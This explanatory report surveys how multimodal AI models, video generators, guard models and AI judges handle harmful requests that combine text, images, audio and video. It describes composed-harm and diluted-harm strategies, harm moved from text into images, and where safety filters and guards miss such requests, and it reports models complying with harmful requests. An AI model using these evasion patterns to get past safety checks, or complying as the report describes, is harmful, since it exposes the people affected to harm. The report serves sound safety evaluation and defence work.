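A model that scores 0.9 on half of the versions and 0.7 on the other half has a σ of 0.1 and a consistency of 0.61. A model that scores 0.3 on every version has a perfect consistency of 1 but is far less safe. Similarly, Unified-IO 2, an older open model, was the most consistent of the 11 models tested and also the least safe.

The table gives the share of understood requests that received a harmful answer, for six of the models.

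| Model | One modality | Text with an image, video or speech | Text with speech and an image or video | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 9% | 11% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7% | 20% | 28% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 21% | 29% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 11% | 21% | 24% | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 5% | 37% | 37% | 0.42 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 60% | 58% | 65% | 0.83 |

VITA-1.5 was among the safest models on requests that used one modality, but it gave harmful answers to more than a third of requests that combined modalities. Newer models weren't always safer, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on these combined requests. The test did not include more recent models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

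The harmful-answer rates are a better guide than the paper's safety scores. For text with speech and visuals, the paper gives Gemini 3 Pro a safety score of 0.75, but its own formula and rates give about 0.64. The rates are also inexact, because five AI models voted on whether each answer was harmful, and their verdict matched human annotators' in 89.6% of a sample of 500.

The one-modality column averages text with images, video and audio, so it doesn't show how well a text test predicts results for the other three. Pan and colleagues showed this in a further experiment. They gave an open model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, extra safety training on either text examples or examples that paired images with text, then measured its harmful answers to four versions of the requests.

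| Safety training | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
| Text examples (HH-Harmless) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| Image and text examples (VLGuard) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |

The two trained versions look equally safe in text tests, but when the prompt includes an image, one gives harmful answers three times as often as the other. A developer who tested only text would have no reason to prefer the safer version. This is direct evidence that text tests miss some of these harms, although it comes from one small model.

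It is less clear that adding more modalities makes a model less safe. Before the extra training, MiniCPM-o did no worse with an image and speech than with an image alone, so the move away from plain text seems to have mattered more. Pan and colleagues point out that seven of the 11 models had their lowest score on a version with both speech and visuals, but half of the 24 versions combine the two, so chance alone would produce about five or six.

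Other researchers have found similar gaps between text and images. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) reports a test of three open models that reason step by step before answering. The test used 100 harmful requests and a written safety reminder. When the requests moved from text into an image, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to 51.5% in LLaVA-CoT, from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision and from 2% to 21% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL.

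A possible reason is that these models have learned to react to harmful wording. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares pairs of inputs that share the same unsafe image and intent, but one has openly harmful text and the other has harmless-sounding text. Inside two open models, the harmful wording produced a much stronger tendency to refuse, although the models represented the meaning of the two inputs similarly. If refusals depend this much on wording, a test that uses openly harmful sentences will overstate how well a model recognises danger in a picture.

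### Speech can be safer, or less safe, than text

Wang and colleagues found that refusals carried over well from text to speech. Given the same harmful requests in both forms, Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% in English text and 92.1% in clear speech. The other models with reported results for both forms refused about as often in speech as in text.

The researchers also tested privacy by asking models to repeat, format or save details such as account numbers and passwords. Gemini 3 Pro disclosed them in 23.9% of cases in text, 77.7% in clear speech and 81.2% when accents and background sounds varied. The open models disclosed them slightly less often in speech than in text, but in at least 61% of cases either way. A developer therefore can't use one overall figure to convert a text score into a speech score. For Gemini 3 Pro, the correction would have to go in opposite directions for refusals and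 for privacy.

The product around a model can matter as much as the modality. In July 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Not the Same Protector*) gave four companies' assistants a message from someone upset and injured after being pushed in an argument. Each assistant received it 30 times as text and 30 times as speech. All four advised getting medical care every time they received the message as text.

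| Assistant | Text app | Voice app | Recording sent through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Gemini | 30 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Grok | 30 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The last column shows that speech alone doesn't explain the missing advice, at least for the three assistants that received the recordings directly. (Claude's developer interface did not accept audio, so the researchers sent a transcript with measurements of the voice.) Voice apps often give shorter answers, which leaves less room for advice, but GPT's spoken replies were about as long as its written ones and still omitted the advice nine times. The apps and the developer interfaces also ran different models, so the experiment can't show which part of the product was responsible. In the one scenario it used, someone who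 tested these assistants by text, or even by sending recordings to the developer interface, would have found no problem with their medical advice.

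## How well do tests of combined modalities work?

Tests of combined modalities can expose serious weaknesses, but they can't give precise harm rates. Video generators comply with many harmful requests that are spread over several inputs, and guard models miss many of these requests. However, AI judges miss much of the harm that human experts see, and some test items have debatable labels. Most of the tests also can't show how much of the harm comes from the combination itself.

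### Isolating the effect of a combination

To find out whether a particular picture and caption cause more harm together than separately, a developer needs to test the pair, each part with a harmless partner, and two harmless parts together. Testing only the original pair isn't enough, because the caption might produce just as many harmful outputs without the picture. The table shows the share of harmful outputs for each combination, using invented numbers.

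| | Harmless caption | Suspect caption |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless picture | 1% | 3% |
| Suspect picture | 2% | 30% |

The suspect picture alone adds 1 percentage point to the baseline of 1%, and the suspect caption alone adds 2. If these effects simply added up, the pair would produce harm 4% of the time. It does so 30% of the time, so the combination accounts for the other 26 points:

effect of combining = both − picture alone − caption alone + neither = 30 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 26

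Medical researchers use the same formula to check whether two treatments interact, as *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* explains. Epidemiologists apply it to pairs of risk factors for a disease and call the result the interaction contrast, as in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*.

A developer could instead multiply the effects. The picture doubles the baseline rate and the caption triples it, so together they should give 6%, and the actual 30% is five times that. The two methods can give different results. If the pair's actual rate were 6%, it would be 2 points above the prediction from adding but equal to the prediction from multiplying. Adding is more useful for safety because it shows how many extra harmful outputs the combination produces. Here, 26 points means 260 more per 1,000 requests than separate tests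 would predict.

Measuring this precisely takes many requests. With 100 requests in each group, the margin of error on the 26-point figure is about 10 points, and with 1,000 it is about 3.

A system can have a result of zero and still be unsafe. With rates of 1%, 30%, 3% and 32%, combining the modalities adds nothing, yet almost a third of the pairs cause harm. Separate tests would have been enough to predict that harm.

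### Harmful requests to video generators

*Multi2AV-Safety*, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, covers all 11 combinations of two or more of text, images, audio and video. The researchers used its 11,024 harmful requests to test four systems that generate video with sound. Three experts, each with at least four years of experience in AI safety research, judged all 32,592 resulting videos. They counted a video as harmful only if it showed the essential harm in the intended scene, so a knife on a table would not count as a stabbing.

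| Generator | Harmful videos, all requests tested | Harmful videos, text with an image |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 91.7% | 86.8% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Seedance 2.0, a commercial service | 34.0% | 37.4% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because daVinci-MagiHuman received no requests containing video and MiniMax-H3 received none that combined only text and audio. Seedance produced no video for 3,804 requests, which the researchers counted as refusals. Of the videos it did produce, 52% were harmful, so its lower rate is largely due to refusals.

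The riskiest combinations differed between systems. Seedance produced harmful videos for at least 36% of requests in every combination that included text and at most 21% in every combination that didn't. LTX-2 produced them much more often for some combinations without text, at 98% for audio with video and 99% for an image with audio. A developer therefore can't rely on another company's results to decide which combinations to test.

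None of these rates isolates the effect of combining inputs, because the researchers did not run the generators on each part alone. The rates for composed harm, where every part is harmless alone, come closest. A harmless part seems unlikely to produce the intended harmful scene by itself, and if none did, the combination would account for the entire harm rate. But a generator can turn a harmless input into a harmful video, so a developer would still have to test each part alone.

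The researchers also tested diluted harm, in which harmless parts surround a harmful one. They took 100 harmful parts and added one, two and then three harmless parts to each.

| Generator | Composed harm with 2, 3 and 4 parts | Diluted harm with 1, 2 and 3 harmless parts added |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 86%, 78%, 60% | 97%, 95%, 86% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 62%, 66%, 70% | 79%, 73%, 83% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 24%, 45%, 74% | 30%, 28%, 36% |

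Harmless additions did little to prevent harmful output. Only LTX-2 became somewhat less likely to produce it, and the small changes for the other two models could be due to chance. The composed-harm figures are harder to compare because the requests with two, three and four parts were not matched in this way. Seedance's rise from 24% to 74% is too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 four-part requests. However, those requests may also have described scenes that were easier to generate.

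The published figures imply that, across all sizes, composed harm succeeded 29% of the time with Seedance and 84% with LTX-2, compared with 35% and 93% for requests with at least one openly harmful part. A developer who tested only requests with an openly harmful part would find most of the harmful videos in this benchmark but miss hundreds from each system.

### AI judges missed harm that experts saw

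Having three people watch 32,592 videos takes a lot of work, so developers often use judge models to score outputs instead. Jiang and colleagues tried three judges from different companies: Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite.

| | Experts | Judge models |
|---|---|---|
| All three gave the same verdict | 96.3% | 62.3% |
| Agreement beyond chance (0 = none, 1 = perfect) | 0.93 | about 0.50 |
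| Videos that the majority called harmful | 75.6% | 49.0% |

(The 0.50 follows from the other published figures.) Even if every video the judges flagged was harmful, their majority verdict missed at least 35% of the videos the experts considered harmful. People who inspected the errors found that the judges had missed harm conveyed jointly by sound and picture, as well as harmful writing and symbols in the frames. The inspection was informal, so it doesn't show what share of the errors involved combined modalities.

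These errors can distort comparisons between systems. The experts found harm in 92% of LTX-2's videos and 79% of daVinci-MagiHuman's, but the judges found it in about 54% of each. A developer relying on the judges would have thought the two generators did equally badly on the requests they received.

Judges that miss joint harm also understate the interaction. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful outputs when a single part is responsible, but only 40% when the harm comes from the combination. In the invented example above, the separate effects account for 4 of the pair's 30 percentage points and the combination for 26. The judge would flag 0.9 × 4 + 0.4 × 26, or 14%, of the outputs for the pair, and 0.9%, 1.8% and 2.7% in the other three groups. The measured interaction would be 14 − 1.8 − 2.7 + 0.9, or about 10 points instead of 26.

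A developer can correct for a judge's errors by having experts label a sample of the outputs:

true harm rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of harm caught − false alarm rate)

If the judge flags 49% of all outputs, and in the sample it catches 62% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the true rate of harmful outputs is about (49 − 5) ÷ (62 − 5), or 77%. The developer would need a separate sample for each system and each class of harm, because the judge's error rates differ between them.

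Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Strong models mostly make different mistakes on simple questions about pictures. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports that of 518 questions that people found easy, only two were answered incorrectly by nine or more of eleven strong models. The three judges of the generated videos shared more of their mistakes. Their published rates imply that all three passed about 33% of the videos, although the experts considered only 24% harmless. All three judges therefore passed at least 11% of the harmful videos.

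High agreement doesn't prove that the experts were right either. They had trained on the same definitions and knew what each video was meant to show. This may have helped them notice harm that an ordinary viewer would miss, or led them to see harm that wasn't there. Even so, the gap of 27 percentage points between the experts and the judges makes it unwise to rely on these judges alone.

### Why a test needs matched safe scenes

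Every request in *Multi2AV-Safety* is harmful, so a guard model that flagged everything would catch 100% of them. A useful test also needs harmless cases that resemble the harmful ones as closely as possible, like the swapped flood captions. A guard could pass easier cases, such as blank pictures and polite captions, without analyzing how the parts fit together.

*MCBench* tests combined modalities with 1,196 scenes, each made up of an image, a sound clip and a written remark. The model has to decide whether the situation is safe. Nearly all the scenes come in matched pairs, in which changing one or two details makes a safe scene unsafe. (The paper's abstract gives 1,196 as the number of pairs, but its tables show that it is the number of scenes.) Average accuracy ranged from 55% to 65% across the eight models in the main comparison, while guessing would give 50%.

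Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the two best, did much better on some kinds of harm than others.

| Kind of harm | Unsafe scenes it missed | Safe scenes it called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 19% | 21% |
| Property damage | 15% | 41% |
| Illegal acts | 27% | 67% |
| Social harm, such as discrimination | 56% | 37% |

OmniVinci, an open model, recognised 93% of the scenes with a risk of property damage, but it also called 83% of the matched safe scenes unsafe. It would have looked excellent if it had been tested only on the risky scenes.

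The researchers conclude that models fixate on one alarming cue and ignore the evidence around it. In their example, a driver receives a text message and uses a voice command. The benchmark labels this "safe", but all three models shown rated it unsafe because of the message. Their answer is defensible, since a message can distract a driver who answers it by voice. The benchmark also labels a scene safe when people whisper to each other in intimidating language, and unsafe only when the whispers are threats. Some of the false alarms may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the labels.

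When the researchers replaced the image and sound with a written list of the decisive conditions, Gemini recognised nearly 100% of the unsafe scenes, but its accuracy on safe scenes fell by 17 percentage points, to roughly 41%. Misperceiving images or sound can't explain these false alarms, because the model received only text.

In the other experiment, models received the full scene and the conditions for both versions, and had to choose which applied. Even with the conditions spelled out, they were right only 65% to 74% of the time. They may have missed the evidence in the image and sound, but some scenes may not have contained it. The researchers' instructions for generating sound clips excluded voices, including whispering and shouting, and the models read the spoken remark as text. A scene that depended on a whispered threat or a dismissive tone could therefore lack that sound. Reviewers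 removed clips that did not match their descriptions, but missing sounds could still be one reason the models did so badly on social harm.

### Missed harm and false alarms in guard models

Developers often report a guard's performance as an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items it catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A guard can get a high F1 score despite raising many false alarms. For example, if 78% of the items in a test are harmful, a guard that flags everything scores 88 out of 100.

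*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that handles text, images, audio and video and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The smaller version scored 84 on harmful requests in text, 92 on those with images, 86 with audio and 78 with video. The image score may be higher than the text score partly because of one collection, SPA-VL, which supplied almost half of the image items and on which the guard scored 99. The guard had trained on other items from SPA-VL. In a part of the training data that Jiang and colleagues reused, all but three of the 3,996 SPA-VL items were harmful, so the guard may have learned to flag anything that looked like them. On three collections of images without text, it scored 69, 72 and 82.

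The audio average also combines very different scores. The guard scored 100 on two collections but only 42 on MuTox, which contains toxic speech in many languages. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover mostly single inputs and pairs, so these scores don't measure how well the guard handles requests with three or four parts.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with the smaller GuardReasoner-Omni model, the general-purpose model Qwen3-Omni, and PerceptGuard, a guard they built. They measured false alarms on 550 harmless combinations of two or three inputs and on 428 harmless image-text pairs in which one part might look unsafe alone.

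| Guard | Missed harm with 2, 3 and 4 inputs | False alarms with 2 and 3 inputs | False alarms on pairs that look unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 26%, 38%, 39% | 24%, 23% | 67% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 37%, 45%, 47% | 10%, 12% | 65% |
| PerceptGuard | 16%, 8%, 4% | 9%, 5% | 43% |

The first two guards missed more harm when requests had more inputs, partly because a larger share of those requests had a hidden purpose. The 100 matched sets avoid this problem because the researchers kept the harmful part the same and added only harmless ones. *GuardReasoner-Omni* missed 27% of the requests with one harmless part and 44% with three. Qwen3-Omni's miss rate rose from 21% to 40%. The added parts therefore made the harm harder for these guards to detect, while the generators still produced harmful videos about as often as before.

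Composed harm was also difficult to detect. In half of those requests, harmless fragments became harmful only when combined in order. *GuardReasoner-Omni* missed 48% of these and Qwen3-Omni missed 51%, compared with 14% and 26% of openly harmful requests.

PerceptGuard missed only 8% of the requests made of harmless fragments. The researchers had trained it to relate its risk score for the whole request, from 0 to 1, to its scores for the parts:

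composed harm: whole ≥ highest part + 0.2

diluted harm with one harmful part: whole ≥ harmful part − 0.05

harmless combination: whole ≤ highest part + 0.05

They penalised the model whenever it broke one of these rules. In the earlier example, a recorded threat was sent with a birthday photograph and other harmless material. The recording scored 0.9, but the average was only 0.3. The rule for diluted harm would require the whole request to score at least 0.85.

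Adding these rules raised the share of harmful requests that PerceptGuard caught from 71% to 76%. Training it to explain its verdicts and recognise different types of harmful request raised it to 86%. That is promising, but the researchers made some of the training examples with the same methods as the benchmark's requests. They kept the scenarios separate, but PerceptGuard still had training that the other guards may not have had.

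The text-only guard Qwen3Guard could not check 39% of the requests because they contained no text. It caught 58% of the others.

### Why two benchmarks disagree about extra modalities

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 guards, including both general-purpose and dedicated models, on a much larger collection of more than 183,000 items from 37 sources. On average, the guards did not miss more harm when requests combined more modalities.

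| Input | Average share of harm missed |
|---|---|
| Text | 14% |
| Image | 11% |
| Audio | 10% |
| Video | 58% |
| Text and image | 17% |
| Text and audio | 13% |
| Text and video | 24% |
| Text, image and audio | 11% |
| Text, video and audio | 7% |

The likely reason is the content of the extra inputs. Many of the combined requests come from *Omni-SafetyBench*, in which a picture may illustrate a harmful request or show it in writing, which can give the guard another chance to detect the harm. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, many of the extra inputs are harmless and make the harm harder to detect. That benchmark's results fit this explanation. *GuardReasoner-Omni* caught 88% of openly harmful requests when all four parts were harmful, but 56% when only one was. The number of modalities is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a request will be to catch.

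Video alone was the clear exception in *Omni-UBench*. MiMo-V2.5, the model with the best overall balance of safety and false alarms, still missed 35% of harmful videos.

Wang and colleagues also tested composed harm, in which a text and an image are harmless separately but harmful together. The next table compares misses on such pairs with false alarms on ordinary questions about pictures and on ordinary pictures with harmless instructions that use wording common in attempts to get around safeguards.

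| Guard | Composed harm missed | Ordinary questions flagged | Harmless requests with suspicious wording flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni, larger version | 27% | 21% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 2% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 42% | 1% | 25% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 88% | 0% | 4% |
| OmniGuard, larger version | 92% | 3% | 3% |
| Average of all 15 | 61% | 17% | 46% |

The guards that detected composed harm most often also raised many false alarms. *GuardReasoner-Omni* flagged 73% of the harmful pairs and 74% of the harmless requests with suspicious wording, so its flags would not help a developer tell the two apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash separated them better. OmniGuard rarely flagged harmless requests but missed nearly all of the composed harm.

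Training a model to act as a guard can also increase both correct flags and false alarms. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni this way, the share of composed harm it caught rose from 37% to 49%, but its false alarm rate on harmless requests with suspicious wording rose from 25% to 47%.

Some guards flagged requests even after the researchers replaced the harmful content with blank images, silence or filler words. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 99% of the blank images and all of the silent recordings. It had caught 69% of the composed harm in the test above, which a developer who had not tried the blank versions could mistake for good performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 flagged almost none of the blank versions. Both are older than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the best current models could work as guards.

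### Can the judges see what they are judging?

A judge or guard has to recognise what is in a picture before it can work out how the picture changes the meaning of a caption. Even strong models make mistakes at this stage. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each, they succeeded only 86% of the time.

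Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar weakness in harder visual tasks, where perception caused 53% of 8,573 failures. The two most common mistakes among all the failures were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or someone's role (20%). Such errors would matter in the news report about the mayor and the treasurer, where the harm depends on whose face appears during the accusation.

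Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary pictures. They also used only text and still images, so they didn't test how well models follow sounds or events in a video. Still, inconsistent answers are a particular problem for matched safety tests, where a single detail separates the safe scene from the unsafe one. Developers can check for inconsistency by running the same judge several times on each output and on slightly altered copies.

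### Synthetic scenes and missing viewers

AI tools produced most of the images, sounds and videos in *Multi2AV-Safety*, and all of the images and sounds in *MCBench*. This lets researchers test thousands of combinations without collecting real harmful material, but it also affects what the tests contain. *MCBench* left out scenes that its image generator refused to make, including some about child safety. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, LTX-2 made some of the input videos and was also one of the models tested on them. It might continue its own footage more easily than footage from other sources, which would raise its harm rate.

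Synthetic scenes also differ from the misinformation that people most often encounter. Most of the visual misinformation that users flag on X is authentic footage with a false caption. Recognising it may require knowing where and when the footage was filmed, but a synthetic scene has no real place or date. *Multi2AV-Safety* includes politically sensitive content but has no separate category for misinformation, so a good score on it would not show that a guard can detect a false caption on real footage of a flood.

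Checking the items with people can remove many faulty ones. For *Humanity's First Exam*, four people independently tried each of 315 draft questions, and the researchers discarded the 64 that fewer than three of them got right. Reviewers then dropped another 115 sets of questions for ambiguous wording, wrong answers or other faults. More than half of the drafts failed, even though most asked about simple things such as colours and counts. People are much more likely to disagree about whether a whispered conversation is safe. Experts checked the items in both safety benchmarks, but asking several newcomers to judge each scene without seeing its label would show which scenes are disputed.

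Measuring the harm itself also requires human participants. The experts who watched the generated videos judged whether each showed the intended harm, but not whether an ordinary viewer would believe it, share it or act on it. For violent or sexual material, the content may be reason enough to block it. For the mayor's false announcement about the tap water, a developer would also want to know how many viewers stopped drinking the water. The same interaction calculation can be used here by replacing the share of harmful outputs with the share of viewers who avoid the water.

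## How much testing of combined modalities is done, and how much is enough?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind test some combinations of modalities before they release a product, but they rarely publish which ones. Their safety documents for the voice and video products GPT-Live, Sora 2 and Gemini Omni Flash report no studies of how the output affects listeners or viewers. Testing every combination in every language would be wasteful. For a voice-and-video assistant, a reasonable minimum would be to test several thousand well-chosen requests, run a trial with a few hundred people and monitor the product after release.

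### What OpenAI publishes

AI companies usually release a model with a system card or model card, which describes how they tested it and what safeguards they added. GPT-6 Astra accepts only text and images, so the only possible combination is text with images, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers. OpenAI sent the model forbidden requests that combined the two and measured how often it answered safely. Its answers were generally safer than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't mention a comparison with matched requests in which the text or image was harmless, so the results don't show how many failures came from the combination.

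GPT-Live is a family of voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI built two tests for its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), one from recordings that users had agreed to share and one from written requests converted to synthetic speech. Both concentrated on cases that OpenAI's older voice models handled badly, so the scores don't reflect performance in ordinary use. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the model it replaced (1 is the best score).

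| Kind of request | Users' recordings, old and new model | Synthetic speech, old and new model |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74, 0.97 | 0.63, 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89, 0.96 | 0.72, 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.57, 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88, 0.82 | 0.72, 0.91 |

On emotional reliance, performance improved clearly on the synthetic requests and declined slightly on the users' recordings, though the decline could be due to chance. OpenAI explains that real users are often more ambiguous, make requests after longer conversations, and persist. A developer who tested only with synthetic speech would have reported progress that real users might not notice.

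Neither test clearly covers what a voice adds to the words. OpenAI transcribed the users' recordings before generating the answers it scored, so the model may have received only the words. The synthetic requests did reach the model as sound, but they began as text, so Kang and colleagues' objection that the harm is still in the words applies. Red teamers also tried childlike voices, impersonation, scams and distorted audio. OpenAI reports that the model followed its rules on voice cloning and impersonation without extra work, but gives no figures for this testing.

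The company did test GPT-Live together with the other models that handle its harder tasks, as in the real product. Testing this setup matters because Lee and colleagues found that voice apps sometimes omitted medical advice that the same companies' models gave through the developer interface.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports a test of the filters around the company's video generator. OpenAI ran thousands of prompts from red teaming through a version of the model that didn't refuse, then checked whether the filters stopped the harmful videos and let the harmless ones through. Depending on the category, the filters stopped 95.1% to 99.7% of the harmful videos and passed 94.6% to 99.1% of the harmless ones.

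Those filters examined video frames, captions and audio transcripts. The news report that shows the mayor's face while the narrator describes a thief could pass all three checks. Sora 2 also had a monitoring model that could reason about several modalities and might have caught the clip. But the published results are totals for each category of content, so they don't separate harm in one modality from harm that depends on the combination of picture and sound.

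### What Google DeepMind publishes

Gemini Omni Flash accepts text, images, audio and video, which can be combined in 11 ways. Google DeepMind's May 2026 model card lists automated and human evaluations during training, red teaming by people outside the development team, automated red teaming and a review before release. It gives no safety results and doesn't identify the combinations the testers tried. Google DeepMind may have tested all of them, but a bank or newspaper assessing the risk from the generator could not tell from the card whether it did.

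Google DeepMind's *Veo 3 Model Card* describes who tested an earlier generator. A group outside the development team designed and ran assurance evaluations, internal and external specialists did the red teaming, and a company council reviewed the results. That independence makes it less likely that the developers' mistakes went unnoticed, but it can't replace published figures.

Some newer cards refer readers to older ones for their evaluation approach. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card refers to the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The card for Gemini 3.5 Audio, which translates and transcribes speech, refers to Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2026). Google DeepMind also relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash to assess the audio model's most severe risks.

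Such borrowing saves much work when models share a design. But according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), that model produces only text, so testing it can't show how people respond to a voice. This would matter for a talking companion, though hardly for a transcription tool. Other results may not carry over either. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the same requests in text and in speech, it refused harmful ones more often in speech but also disclosed private details far more often.

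Outside researchers have shown that a fuller report is possible. Jiang and colleagues published harm rates for all 11 input combinations of Seedance 2.0, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance. The rates differed widely between combinations, which a single overall score would have hidden.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking four risks in its most capable models: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company committed not to release a model that still rated "high" on any of these after safeguards. Under this policy, it tested in 2024 how far GPT-4o's text and voice changed political opinions, and it published the model's system card with a scorecard of the tracked risks.

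OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in a new version in April 2025. It said it would handle the risk in other ways, including its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The tracked categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied the same three to GPT-Live, even though that product is made for conversation.

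There is a case for the change, since the new framework limits tracking to risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and whose harm is sudden or irreversible. Gradual shifts in political opinion and the $25.6 million fraud at Arup don't fit that description well. But risks that fall short of catastrophe can still deserve measurement. Bans and investigations may reduce persuasion by people who break the rules, but the company learns little from them about how much its assistant influences people who use it as intended.

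In the Sora 2 results, the filters stopped 95.5% of the harmful videos in a category called "violative political persuasion". This figure measures how well OpenAI enforced its content rules, but not whether the videos would have persuaded anyone or whether the ones that got through were the most convincing.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the severe risks covered by its own framework. The two companies therefore disagree about whether a model's influence on people belongs among the risks that can delay a release.

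### A duty to label and a duty to evaluate

Law could settle part of that disagreement. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for satire and art. The Act set both duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks.

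These are duties to label, so a company can meet them without knowing how often its generator will fake a mayor's announcement or how many viewers will believe it. It does need to test its marks, because they must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible.

A different part of the Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce this from August 2026. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed. Signatories must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and should evaluate models in the modalities relevant to each risk. OpenAI has therefore agreed to consider manipulation for its most capable models, although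 its own framework no longer tracks it.

However, the code defines harmful manipulation narrowly, as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. A voice assistant that leads one lonely user to rely on it, or a cloned voice used to cheat one pensioner, would probably fall outside this definition. The word "relevant" also leaves room for judgement, so a developer could assess manipulation in text, argue that the danger lies there, and leave out speech.

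China also requires both labelling and safety assessment. Since September 2025, it has required visible or audible labels on much AI-generated text, images, audio and video, along with hidden labels in the files. Separate rules from 2023 require a security assessment of public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Services that pass the assessment must still follow the labelling rules, which don't test whether a system behaves safely.

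A label can also disappear. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), Sora's videos carried visible marks, invisible marks and C2PA metadata, a signed record of where a file came from. OpenAI also kept search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. But filming a video off a screen doesn't copy its metadata, and the AI video of missiles over Tel Aviv lost its notice when another user posted it with a new caption. To learn how much protection a label gives, evaluators would have to study what viewers see after a few reposts.

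### Are there too many combinations to test?

The most practical objection to fuller testing is its size. A system with n modalities can include or omit each one, which gives 2ⁿ possible selections. Removing the n selections with a single modality and the one with none leaves

combinations = 2ⁿ − n − 1

Three modalities can be combined in 4 ways, four in 11 and five in 26, counting every combination of two or more. Jiang and colleagues showed that testing 11 combinations is manageable, but the number of tests grows quickly when other factors also vary. Testing 11 combinations in 20 languages and on eight harmful topics would involve 1,760 settings, and 100 requests in each would total 176,000.

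Even text evaluation can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that running HELM, a large set of tests for language models, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Video takes far more computing to generate than text, and people need longer to check it. Models also change quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 cards for the Gemini family alone, dated between February and November 2026.

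Instead of testing all 1,760 settings, developers could test each combination of modalities in each language with one topic, rotating the topics so that one setting covers fraud, the next harassment, and so on. That takes 11 × 20 = 220 settings, or 22,000 requests. Because there are only eight topics, every topic can still appear at least once with every language and with every combination of modalities. But seven in eight settings would go untested, so developers could miss a failure that occurs only with, for example, Hindi speech, a photograph and a medical question.

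A developer can also reduce the number of combinations it has to test by restricting the product. When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it accepted no video uploads, restricted uploaded images of realistic people and blocked text requests for videos of public figures. Google DeepMind held back the function in Gemini Omni Flash that changes what people say in existing footage. Each restriction postpones some combinations until the company has had time to test them, but it can also block harmless uses, such as dubbing one's own holiday videos.

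It is better to divide testing among the remaining combinations by use and severity than to test them all equally. Suppose an assistant has 500,000 conversations a week that combine speech with the camera and 10,000 that combine speech with an uploaded document. A pilot test suggests that one in 10,000 camera conversations goes badly, compared with one in 100 document conversations. The document feature then causes about 100 bad conversations a week and the camera about 50, although people use the camera 50 times as often. If the camera failures are wrong doses of medicine and the document failures are rude summaries, the camera still deserves more testing.

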